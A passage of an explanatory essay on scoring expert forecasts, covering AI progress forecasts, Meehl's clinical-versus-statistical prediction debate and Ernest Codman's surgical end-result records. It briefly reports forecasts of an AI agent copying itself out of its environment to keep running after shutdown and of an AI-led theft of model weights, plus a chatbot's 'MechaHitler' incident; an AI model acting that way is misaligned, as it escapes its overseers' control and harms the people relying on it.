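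Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than people who expected them later. The tournament also found no link between accuracy and long-term views.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The group later graded its own forecasts. For each measurable prediction, it compared the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's.

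The result depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged over categories of prediction, whereas a plain average over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors had a good reason not to let those dominate, and they published both results. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the result similarly depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of their model's central path but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

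In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, and reported that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance. Within nine months, the group had found that its scenario was too fast, but also that its model underestimated the speed-up. The November finding is less certain because METR's estimate had a wide range. Still, the group published a list of possible reasons for the model's error within a week of seeing the evidence.

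### Forecasts that fell behind in 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, but in January 2026 she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting about $17 billion. She had also been somewhat too optimistic about most of the benchmarks.

She then made ten new, easy-to-score forecasts for 2026. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about 20%. If she was well calibrated, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. By March, she thought a separate set of forecasts, about software engineering, was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

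Cotra scored all ten in August, with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. AI had beaten Pokémon games and solved the hardest problem at that summer's mathematics olympiad, and it could probably make a passable visual novel. A four-minute film with a coherent plot seemed close. Nobody could point to a documented case of an AI organizing a child's birthday party. Fable's assessment was that it had probably happened anyway, but Sol's was doubtful, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably done only one, producing a publishable mathematics paper. It had proved the theorems, but some readers doubted that it could write them up well enough.

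Planned Obsolescence (2026) sums this up as milestones arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That figure is an impression, not a calculation. With more than four months to go, AI had completed about three of the easier tasks and at most one of the harder ones, which is only somewhat ahead of her stated probabilities.

The widest comparison came in October, when Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months at forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and himself. Many came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). Todd compared the forecast numbers with the actual ones without using a common formula such as the Brier score.

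Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that by July. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists predicted, but AI reached 94% in September. Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

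Company leaders were the only group Todd found too optimistic, and only slightly. By his account, a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. That generous allowance lets a prediction come true at triple the stated time, and leaders have some power to make their own predictions come true. Even so, Todd's finding counts against dismissing their forecasts as marketing. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

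Outsiders have also checked skeptics' records. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu discloses his own financial interests and examines the critic Ed Zitron's claim in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% that year and 22% the next. *2025 in AI predictions* covers both skeptics and enthusiasts. It marks the critic Gary Marcus correct about tasks he said AI would not manage in 2025, and marks "false" an enthusiast's 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem that year. The forecast had a squared error of 0.36, but a 60% forecast can't be false. The enthusiast was wrong about 2025 but looks much closer than the median researcher.

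### The few tests of harm

Nearly all of these forecasts were about what AI can do or how much it earns. Some in the AI Digest survey were about danger, with respondents predicting whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also rose, though the median forecast was 30%. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for saying 50% each time. Nobody could score the question on persuasion because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

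Epoch AI concluded that respondents had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create such weapons. It noted that another study had found superforecasters and biology experts making the same mistake. But the survey used OpenAI's rating to resolve the question, so strictly speaking, respondents had misjudged what rating OpenAI would give.

A laboratory experiment from the same year gives a different picture. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether participants completed three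 core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

This counts against the claim that the AI of mid-2025 could turn novices into capable virologists, but it doesn't show that AI was no help. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to detect a modest effect, and the models are now well over a year old. The result is compatible with OpenAI's higher rating, which applied to people with some basic training and, in Epoch AI's view, fitted a model released after the experiment. Still, a forecaster who doubted the danger in 2025 looks wrong if scored against OpenAI's rating and fairly sensible if scored against the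 experiment.

The *AI 2027* authors also relied on developers' ratings when they graded their prediction that AI could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons. They judged it on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. They were less sure about their prediction that chatbots would produce no more unprovoked incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but users partly provoked it, and the authors could not decide how much the provocation should count.

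One forecast about AI in the 2024 US election shows how lenient a grade can be. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In 2023 it predicted that authorities would investigate a generative AI company over misuse during the election campaign. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) still lists this as a partial hit, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." Even if authorities had opened an investigation, that would not have shown whether AI had misled voters.

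Some newer forecasts of harm will be easier to check. The same report predicts that within a year an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model, and that a deployed AI agent will copy itself out of its environment and keep running after the original shuts down. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems by the end of 2026. Her number is far more precise than "very low", but one year without such a loss of control would barely test it.

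### Why the scorers are mostly small

For people who forecast in public, a good record helps their careers, and candor about a bad one can win trust. Scoring also helps them with their work. The AI Futures Project, for example, used the 65% figure to push back the remaining dates in its scenario. None of these people had released a product based on a forecast, so they risked little by admitting a mistake. A developer that marked its own "very low" as wrong would be admitting a mistake about a model that people were using.

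Individuals can also score forecasts without anyone's permission, as Cotra does with her own on a personal blog. Outsiders mostly score what is easy to look up, such as benchmark results and revenue. When they assess a company's claim, they may first have to define what would make it true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* does this for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, and gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. The article gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with earlier milestones would have been better.

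Large organizations can publish forecasting scores when they want to. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed the 69 that had resolved, and Open Philanthropy published the results on its website. But the forecasts came from Metaculus users, so a bad score would not have embarrassed anyone at Open Philanthropy.

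## Experts who trust their judgment over a formula

Clinical psychologists had more at stake when researchers scored their predictions, because the studies tested whether a simple formula could do part of their job. Researchers made the first such comparisons in the 1920s. The argument over these studies grew heated after the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, in 1954, and it has never fully ended.

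Meehl asked only which of two methods of prediction is right more often. Suppose a hospital has a file with a patient's test scores, life history and nurses' notes, and someone has to predict whether the patient will recover. In *clinical prediction*, an expert reads the file and makes a judgment. In *statistical prediction*, also called actuarial prediction, someone puts the same facts into a fixed formula or table.

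In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, Meehl (1956) wrote that clinicians so universally interpreted test results in their heads that most found it "shocking, if not somehow sinful" to imagine any other way.

### How to run a fair comparison

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates Meehl's two main ground rules for comparing experts with formulas. The expert and the formula should work from the same data. The formula also shouldn't get credit for fitting chance patterns in the cases used to build it, so researchers usually test it on new ones. They then check both sets of predictions against what happened.

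The comparison is between two ways of combining facts, whatever kind of facts they are, so a formula can include an expert's opinion as an input. A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale. Some items were highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The psychiatrists supplied these ratings, but a fixed rule added them up.

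The formulas were often crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, and counted how many were facts that experts considered favorable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while Burgess's count produced a prediction for every man.

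Most studies broke Meehl's first rule by giving the expert more information than the formula. In 1943, for example, Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors with a formula for predicting first-year grades. The formula used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counselors had both of these, plus further tests, an interview and an eight-page form that the student had filled out. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, but were less accurate for men.

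Three other comparisons show how much the gap can vary. A correlation of 0 means predictions have no relation to outcomes, and 1 means a perfect match.

| Prediction | Experts | Formula | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of electroshock therapy for 343 patients | 45% correct | 81% correct | Grove and Meehl |
| Which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years | 74% correct | 82% correct | Dawes and colleagues |
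| Which Pennsylvania parolees would fail within a year | Correlation of 0.06 at best | Correlation of 0.22 | Dawes and colleagues |

The electroshock percentages pool five categories of outcome. A staff meeting at the hospital decided how well each patient in that study had done. Grove and Meehl suspect that this inflated the psychiatrists' score, but the psychiatrists still did much worse than the formula. The parole formula also beat the experts, but its correlation of 0.22 would leave a parole board wrong about a great many people.

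### What the studies add up to

By 1954 there were about 20 comparisons of experts with formulas, and the formula had done at least as well in all of them. Meehl had originally counted one as a win for the experts, but it turned out to contain a statistical error.

William Grove later led a much larger meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It covered 136 studies of predictions about health and human behavior, from medical diagnosis to parole violations. Grove's team counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was about as large as the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. The eight studies that favored experts had no obvious feature in common, so they don't indicate where an expert might be the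 better choice. Training and experience made little or no difference to how experts compared with the formula.

Nearly half of the studies found no practically important difference between clinicians and formulas. But a formula is rarely worse, which matters if it is also cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a US veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Grove and Meehl admit, however, that the saving can disappear. A commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30 in the 1990s, while a clinician earning $30 an hour usually needed only 10 to 40 minutes to interpret the same test.

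A 2006 meta-analysis of 67 studies, all of mental health practitioners, came to the milder conclusion that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in its strictest set of comparisons. The gap depended on what people were predicting, where the data came from and how much information each side had.

Doctors have done better against formulas than psychologists have. One review of rules for diagnosing disease found few good comparisons, and in those the rules were rarely superior to a doctor's judgment. Dawes and colleagues also note exceptions in medicine, which they explain by pointing out that the doctors had examined the patients, while the formula used only recorded data. In one study, a specialist in intensive care did better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Its successor, APACHE-III, later did better than such specialists at predicting which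 patients would survive to leave the hospital. That fits the explanation, but one improved formula doesn't show that doctors would lose their advantage in every case.

#### Why a formula can beat the person it imitates

Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he built a formula that predicted the clinician's own ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When he compared the formulas with the diagnoses, every formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

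The formula applied the clinician's usual way of weighing the evidence to every patient, without adding any knowledge the clinician lacked, whereas the clinician might weigh the same score differently on another day. The improvement was small, but researchers repeated the result in 15 studies of various kinds of prediction.

### The arguments against formulas

Grove and Meehl list 17 objections and answer each one. Because they wrote the objections as well as the answers, some objections may sound weaker than a good opponent would have made them, but a few are serious.

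Many clinicians said that statistics describe groups, while they had to decide about one unique person. Grove and Meehl reply with a story about a dictator who makes a prisoner play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers. The prisoner can choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers or one with five bullets. The odds clearly matter to that choice, even though the prisoner will play only once.

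The reply works because everyone knows the odds for each revolver. Real people belong to many groups at once, each with its own odds. Meehl, then 75, used himself as an example. His chance of dying within a year was one figure based on white men his age, higher based on those with his heart valve problem, and lower based on those who also walked five miles a day. Statisticians call the group used to estimate the odds the *reference class*. Grove and Meehl accept that choosing one is a real problem and suggest no complete solution.

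#### The broken leg

Another objection, which Meehl himself raised in 1954, is that an expert may notice something important that the formula leaves out. For example, a formula might give a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. If the professor breaks a leg on Wednesday and is put in a hip cast, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula.

Clinicians argued that their patients often had psychological "broken legs", facts that justify overriding a formula. Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and disagree about 20. They are equally accurate on the other 80, and exactly one of them is right in each of the 20 disputed cases. If the clinician is right in 12 of those, the clinician makes four more correct predictions than the formula. Since clinicians hardly ever do better than the formula overall,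 they must be wrong at least about as often as they are right when they disagree with it.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. In some of the disputed cases the clinician may have spotted a real exception, like the broken leg, and in others merely weighed the usual facts inconsistently, so good overrides could be hidden among bad ones. Grove and Meehl acknowledge this, and they knew of no study that had separated the two. They advise overriding a formula only rarely, when a fact is as obvious as a leg in a cast and its consequences are as certain.

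Letting experts adjust a formula freely has gone badly in the few experiments that tried it. In one, researchers asked people which of two baseball players had won an annual award, and told them that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less. On average, both groups did worse than they would have by always following the rule.

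#### Dignity, and better clinicians

Some clinicians felt that a formula treats a patient as an object. Grove and Meehl find this objection "especially offensive". In their view, caring about someone means making the decision most likely to help, and a clinician can deliver a formula's advice as kindly as any other. When the psychology department at the University of Oregon began using a formula based on grades and test scores to screen applicants for graduate study, some critics called it dehumanizing. But the department published the formula and each score's chance of admission, so that people with no chance could save themselves the fee and the effort. That seems more respectful than collecting $25 from applicants it was sure to reject.

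Others said the studies had tested poor clinicians, or clinicians who had never learned from their mistakes. In one experiment, Goldberg told judges immediately whether each diagnosis was right, for 861 cases, and they were still much less accurate than a simple formula. In other studies, feedback sometimes made the weaker clinicians as accurate as the better ones, but not more accurate than the formula.

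An individual clinician could still claim to be an exception. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which one or two of the 100 beat the formula. A clinician who claims to belong to that top 1% might be right, but can't know it without keeping a record of successes and failures. This reply matters most outside psychology, because it applies to anyone who claims unusual skill, whether or not a formula is better.

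Robert Holt, Meehl's friendly critic for 40 years, conceded the main point in 1986. He wrote that if many clinicians still believed they could outpredict a suitable computer program, this was "not only foolish but at times unethical of them".

### Why they resisted anyway

Bad arguments against formulas don't prove bad motives, and Grove and Meehl discuss motives only after answering the objections. The best-known motive is fear of losing work, which Meehl called the "threat of technological unemployment" in a 1986 article. If two social workers with a formula can advise judges as well as 20 without one, 18 of the 20 have reason to worry about their jobs. Pride is a separate motive. Grove and Meehl compare clinicians to senior law partners who learn that paralegals can predict court rulings as well as they do. The partners would be unhappy even if their jobs were safe.

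Later researchers tested the first of these motives on people who hire staff. Structured interviews, which put the same questions to every candidate and score the answers on a fixed scale, predict job performance better than informal conversation, but many employers still prefer conversation. *Threat of Technological Unemployment* (Nolan, Carter and Dalal, 2016) found that managers got less credit for a hiring decision when they used structured methods. Managers expected this, and worry about looking less valuable to their employers made them less willing to use such methods.

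That supports Meehl's idea, but it measures intentions, and the effect may not be easy to manage. In a follow-up study, Nolan, Dalal and Carter (2020) asked 360 people with hiring experience about the two kinds of interview. They suspected that praising structured interviews would make the fear worse. The praise did affect the fear, but not in the ways they expected.

Grove and Meehl thought poor education was probably the biggest cause of resistance. Many practitioners had never heard of the studies, and their teachers had assumed that clinical experience was proof enough. A lack of feedback made this easier to believe, because clinicians who seldom learn what became of their patients can remember the successes they happen to hear about without seeing anything in their daily work that contradicts them.

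People with no job to protect also turn away from formulas. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants choose whether their reward would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Publishing a method's error rate could therefore put people off using it even when it is better than the alternative, which gives any institution with a formal method a reason not to disclose the method's errors.

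The same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found a partial remedy. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts even slightly. This is in some tension with the baseball experiment, since the freedom to change a formula's forecasts makes people more willing to use it but can also make it less accurate. Allowing only small changes is probably a fair compromise, because it limits the damage a bad adjustment can do.

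### Where formulas took over

Insurance companies long ago gave statistics priority over a doctor's judgment. A doctor examines the applicant, but Grove and Meehl write that the company follows the statistics if a strong statistical finding conflicts with the doctor's recommendation. Consumer lenders now routinely use credit scores. The bankruptcy study in the table suggests what lenders could gain from using a formula, although it covered firms rather than households.

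Insurers and large lenders probably adopted formulas for practical reasons. They handle thousands of similar cases, their own records show who died or failed to repay, and they lose money when they misjudge a case. Also, the company's managers decide whether to adopt a formula, rather than the loan officers whose judgment it replaces.

At Oregon the experts adopted the formula themselves, perhaps because it spared them tedious work. Robyn Dawes, who taught there, had found that a cutoff based on grades and test scores could have removed 55% of the applicants the admissions committee rejected and none of those it accepted. He then tested the cutoff on the next year's applicants. He told his colleagues that they would see only people above it, but secretly passed along anyone below it who seemed to have a special strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of those applicants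 high enough to have a chance of admission. The professors used the formula for the easy rejections and chose among the remaining applicants themselves.

Parole boards moved more slowly. Illinois's own parole board published Burgess's study in 1928, and some boards later used statistical tables. But half a century after Burgess, Pennsylvania still relied on an interviewer, who saw the prisoner's file and recommended whether to grant parole. In 743 cases decided in 1977 and 1978, the board followed the interviewer every time but once. About a quarter of those released failed on parole within a year, and the interviewers' ratings were almost useless for predicting which ones. A formula using the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules did a little better. The interviewers could see all three facts. (The follow-up left out prisoners whom the board had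 refused to release, but it had released 85% of them, so this probably didn't distort the result much.)

Courts, prisons and hospitals now widely use risk assessment tools. In a meta-analysis covering 45,673 judgments, these tools predicted offending better than unaided judgment did. But unaided judgment is a low standard, and the tools still make many mistakes. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, a summary for health workers, describes a 2012 review by Seena Fazel and colleagues of studies covering 24,827 people. The tools were good at identifying people at low risk, but only 52% of those rated at moderate or high risk of committing any offense went on to offend. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using the tools as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release.

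### What carries over to AI

An AI developer can honestly make one of the 17 objections, that it has no formula. Grove and Meehl grant that nobody can use a method that doesn't exist, and they call the debate irrelevant to people who make this objection truthfully. To fit a formula for AI catastrophe, a statistician would need records of many advanced AI systems, including some that had caused a catastrophe, and no such records exist. The reference class is also much less clear than it was for Meehl's heart. A new model might belong with earlier models, with other dangerous technologies or with nothing at all, and each choice gives a different answer. The 136 studies therefore don't show that a developer's staff would judge the risk of catastrophe less accurately than a formula.

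Grove and Meehl argue that experts can predict well from a theory of causes only if the theory is fairly complete, they can observe the things it mentions, and they can measure those things accurately. They thought that no social science met any of these conditions. It would be hard to argue that the study of AI risk meets all three, because some of Anthropic's research tests had become so easy that they no longer showed what its models could do.

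Formulas do exist for nearer and more measurable claims. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that continued current trends. But the objection that the world changes is stronger in AI than it was in psychology. A trend fitted before October 2025 would have missed the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic. Grove and Meehl recommend checking formulas regularly and updating them after a major change. They also point out that such changes mislead experts, as the record of AI forecasts confirms.

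Goldberg built his formulas from clinicians' ratings rather than from outcomes, and a developer could do something similar. It could decide in advance how to weigh test results and staff opinions, then apply the same rule to every model, which might remove some inconsistency. But researchers know that Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the clinicians only because they could compare both with the patients' diagnoses. Without outcomes to check, a developer could keep applying a wrong rule without knowing it.

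The case for recording how often experts are right applies to AI with or without a formula. Grove and Meehl thought that a clinic needed only "someone tallying the hits and misses" over a few hundred cases, and they would have given the job to a first-year trainee. Developers make far fewer judgments about catastrophe than a clinic makes about patients, but their staff also make many smaller predictions that someone could check within months, such as those in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. Goldberg's 861 trials are a reason not to expect the staff to improve very much as a result, but other people could still use the record to decide how far to trust them.

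## Threats to rank, income and legal position

Grove and Meehl wanted someone to count how often a clinic's predictions were right and wrong. Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, had proposed much the same for hospitals forty years before Meehl's book came out. Surgeons were not at risk of being replaced by a formula, so their reaction shows more clearly what people fear about having their results recorded.

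### The end result card

Codman came from an established Boston family and trained at Harvard. He joined the surgical staff of Massachusetts General Hospital, partly, he admitted, through family connections. Around 1900 he began to think about what he called the end result idea, that a hospital should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, if it hadn't, ask why.

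Codman (1918), in *A Study in Hospital Efficiency*, describes the card he designed for this. The surgeon wrote down the patient's symptoms, the diagnosis he based the treatment on, the main points of the treatment, any complications in the hospital and the final diagnosis. Someone added the result each year afterward. The first diagnosis was in effect a prediction, and the card put it next to what the doctors later found. In one sample entry, a surgeon removes a gangrenous appendix and the result a year later is "perfect". In another, surgeons open a patient's abdomen and find nothing, and a year later the patient is no better. Codman thought that even a hospital trustee with no medical training could tell which had gone well.

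When a result was less than perfect, a reviewer marked the cause. Four codes covered errors of skill, judgment, diagnosis, and care or equipment. Others covered incurable disease, a patient's refusal of treatment, and accidents that nobody knew how to prevent. Donabedian (1989), in *The End Results of Health Care*, points out that a bad outcome was only a reason to examine the care, so Codman's system combined outcome scoring with process review. Codman estimated that the chief of a 60-bed service could read a week's cards in an hour.

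### Who would lose by it

Codman bluntly explained why hospitals did not track their surgeons' results. Few surgeons had results so much better than their colleagues' that they would want a comparison, and the results as a whole might not impress the public. The analysis would take time that nobody was paying for. A superintendent who insisted on good results would lose his job. Patients and the public would benefit, but they assumed that somebody was already checking.

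The surgeons also had their rank to protect. Massachusetts General promoted by seniority, although its trustees had formally resolved to choose the fittest candidate. A surgeon could count on his turn, but a record of results might let a junior overtake him. Rank was also worth a lot of money, and Codman compared hospital posts to seats on the stock exchange. A post came with assistants, equipment and a steady supply of operations to practice on, and it gave the surgeon a reputation that let him charge rich private patients high fees.

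Surgeons whose rank was higher than their results deserved had the most to lose, and they had a say in whether to keep records. Senior surgeons with excellent results also had little reason to push for scoring, since they were already at the top. Donabedian notes that doctors stood to lose some power to the trustees and the superintendent, who would be able to question their work.

Doctors outside the hospital had their own reason to avoid a surgeon who kept such records. Codman recalled that when his own early cases went wrong, he wanted help from someone whose name would reassure the family, not from a man who would "put down my error in a book and publish it". Other doctors presumably felt the same about him.

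### Applying for the top job

Codman resigned in 1914, just after the trustees had promoted the man ahead of him. On the day he learned that they had accepted his resignation, he applied to be surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his results over the previous ten years had been better than the other surgeons'. He wanted to force the trustees either to compare results or to admit that they promoted by seniority, but they chose someone else.

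Codman couldn't prove his claim, because nobody had scored the other surgeons. He couldn't document his own successes either. He asked Massachusetts General for permission to invite his former patients to a small private hospital he had opened in 1911, so he could examine them. He also wanted to tell them they could come to him for future operations. The administrator offered to let him examine them at Massachusetts General instead, but Codman said he didn't have time to do that. A committee backed the administrator. One of its members, Richard Cabot, said that if every surgeon had this privilege, "we should have no clinic left".

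Codman therefore published his failures. Of the 1,741 patients he had operated on at Massachusetts General, 141 had died, and he listed them all, with notes on each. Most had been emergency cases. He picked out ten deaths as the most open to criticism, including that of a 39-year-old woman who died two days after he removed her appendix. He wrote that he must have missed the real cause of her illness entirely.

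These deaths come to 8% of his patients, which is weak evidence of his skill. Younger surgeons got many of the desperate cases that arrived at night, and no one had calculated the death rate for any other surgeon. Codman partly understood this problem, and argued that the chiefs in a well-run hospital should have a higher death rate than their juniors because they should take the hardest cases. But he never developed a statistical method of risk adjustment, and his claim to be the best surgeon amounted to a challenge to his colleagues to open their records.

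### The quarrel of 1915

In January 1915 Codman chaired a meeting of the local medical society on hospital efficiency and unveiled a six-foot-long cartoon. It showed the wealthy residents of Boston's Back Bay as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs toward Harvard's doctors. It also showed the hospital's trustees and the president of Harvard wondering whether they dared tell the ostrich the truth about its operations. Some of the audience walked out and others stood up to protest, though Codman thought most were amused.

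He had to resign as chairman of the society, and he lost friends, income and his teaching post at Harvard. He had already resigned from Massachusetts General Hospital the year before, although the hospital's own Russell Museum says he was ousted over the affair. The hospital took him back more than a decade later.

It is hard to tell how much Codman was punished for tracking results and how much for his ostrich cartoon. He had published results before without such trouble. In 1902 he reported how one colleague's surgical patients were doing the following summer or later, and in 1905 he published the results of brain surgery at Massachusetts General. The hospital kept him on its staff for years afterward. By 1915 he was using results to demand another man's job and accusing his colleagues of putting money first. The earlier papers suggest that surgeons could tolerate outcome scoring as long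 as nobody's position depended on it.

### The first to publish

Codman's own hospital had about ten beds in a converted apartment house. By August 1916 it had treated 337 patients, and he published a short account of every one. The first account describes a man of 35 whom Codman operated on for an ulcer. He found no ulcer, removed a normal appendix and recorded the case as his own error of diagnosis. Five of the 260 patients he operated on there died in the hospital, and he classed all five deaths as errors of judgment. *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), a review in the journal *The Hospital*, called his notes "extraordinarily frank" and credited this frankness with making the work new.

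Codman's earlier reports had brought him letters of congratulation but only one patient. On average, fewer than half of his hospital's beds were full, and he lost $5,584.54 in five years, even after putting all the surgical fees he earned there into running it.

A reader of these reports could count five deaths at Codman's hospital but could not compare them with the results of other surgeons in the city, which may have been worse, because those surgeons had published no such list. His rivals could also repeat his admission that he was not a skillful operator, and they had made no similar admissions themselves. Codman saw that he was penalized because he was the only one doing this. If every surgeon accepted responsibility in this way, he wrote, the burden would be "pretty well distributed". Until that happened, each surgeon was better off waiting for the others to go first.

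Codman's record was also less impartial than it looked, because he graded himself and readers had only his word for the results. After listing his technical failures, he concluded that they were "the weaknesses of modern surgery, not my weaknesses", and that his hospital needed more patients, not more skill. He may have been right, but most surgeons would probably conclude the same about themselves. His report supports his proposal that trustees audit surgical results as they audited the accounts.

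Publishing worked better when several surgeons did it together. In 1916 a group of Boston surgeons who had operated in front of visiting colleagues published the result of every operation. Massachusetts General and the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital started to print summaries of patient deaths in their annual reports. Massachusetts General also adopted end result cards, and Codman believed his plans would have succeeded if the First World War had not interrupted them. When he returned from the army in 1919, his hospital was closed and he had large debts.

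Codman wrote in his 1918 book that other doctors had already stopped sending him patients, and he listed the cartoon first among the reasons. Margo, in *Ernest A. Codman and the idea of medical accountability*, instead blames the book itself for the end of those referrals.

### What the surgeons kept

The American College of Surgeons, founded in 1913, made Codman chairman of its committee on hospital standards. The College's first official standard, which fit on one page, dates to December 1919 (American College of Surgeons, *The "Minimum Standard" Document*). It required an organized medical staff, accurate records, safe facilities, and suitable services for diagnosis and treatment (Jacobs, 2026, *75 Years of Accreditation Reflect a Surgical Legacy*). A hospital could meet all of these requirements without showing that its patients got better.

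The College had kept Codman's demand for good records but dropped the public comparison of results. Even so, only 89 of the 692 hospitals it surveyed (13%) passed.

Doctors kept a private version of Codman's review. In morbidity and mortality conferences, which hospitals still hold, they discuss deaths and complications among themselves. *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds* traces these conferences to Codman and reports that doctors had resisted the committee he proposed because they were reluctant to involve outsiders.

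The College's program later passed to the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals. By Margo's account, the Commission accepted only in 1987 that it needed to study outcomes. Doctors and hospitals objected, partly on legal grounds, and the Commission compromised by letting them measure quality through equipment and procedures instead.

### Errors on paper

Codman also worried about lawsuits. A private surgeon could lose his fortune to "a just or unjust legal decision", he wrote, while the charitable hospitals escaped responsibility for carelessness. His best example of concealment was the surgical sponge left inside a patient. Everyone involved kept quiet to protect the surgeon and the hospital, and as a result many hospitals went years without taking adequate steps to prevent the error. Yet Codman believed he had shown that a surgeon could publish his errors and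 "keep out of the courts".

Codman might have fared worse seventy years later. Berwick (1989), in *E.A. Codman and the Rhetoric of Battle*, estimated that a modern Codman would have about a 20% chance of being sued for malpractice in the next year. If he were sued, the patient's lawyers would ask for his record cards in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. His employer might use the cards to set his pay, and his hospital might have to report him to the state. Berwick thought even Codman would hesitate, because he would doubt that others would use his records to learn rather than to accuse.

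Legal discovery can reach records that nobody meant to publish. A hospital that keeps its scores private avoids embarrassment in the newspapers, but a court may still order it to produce them. An organization can rule out that risk entirely only by never recording scores, because it can't destroy its records once it expects a lawsuit. It therefore has reason to be cautious when someone first proposes to keep score.

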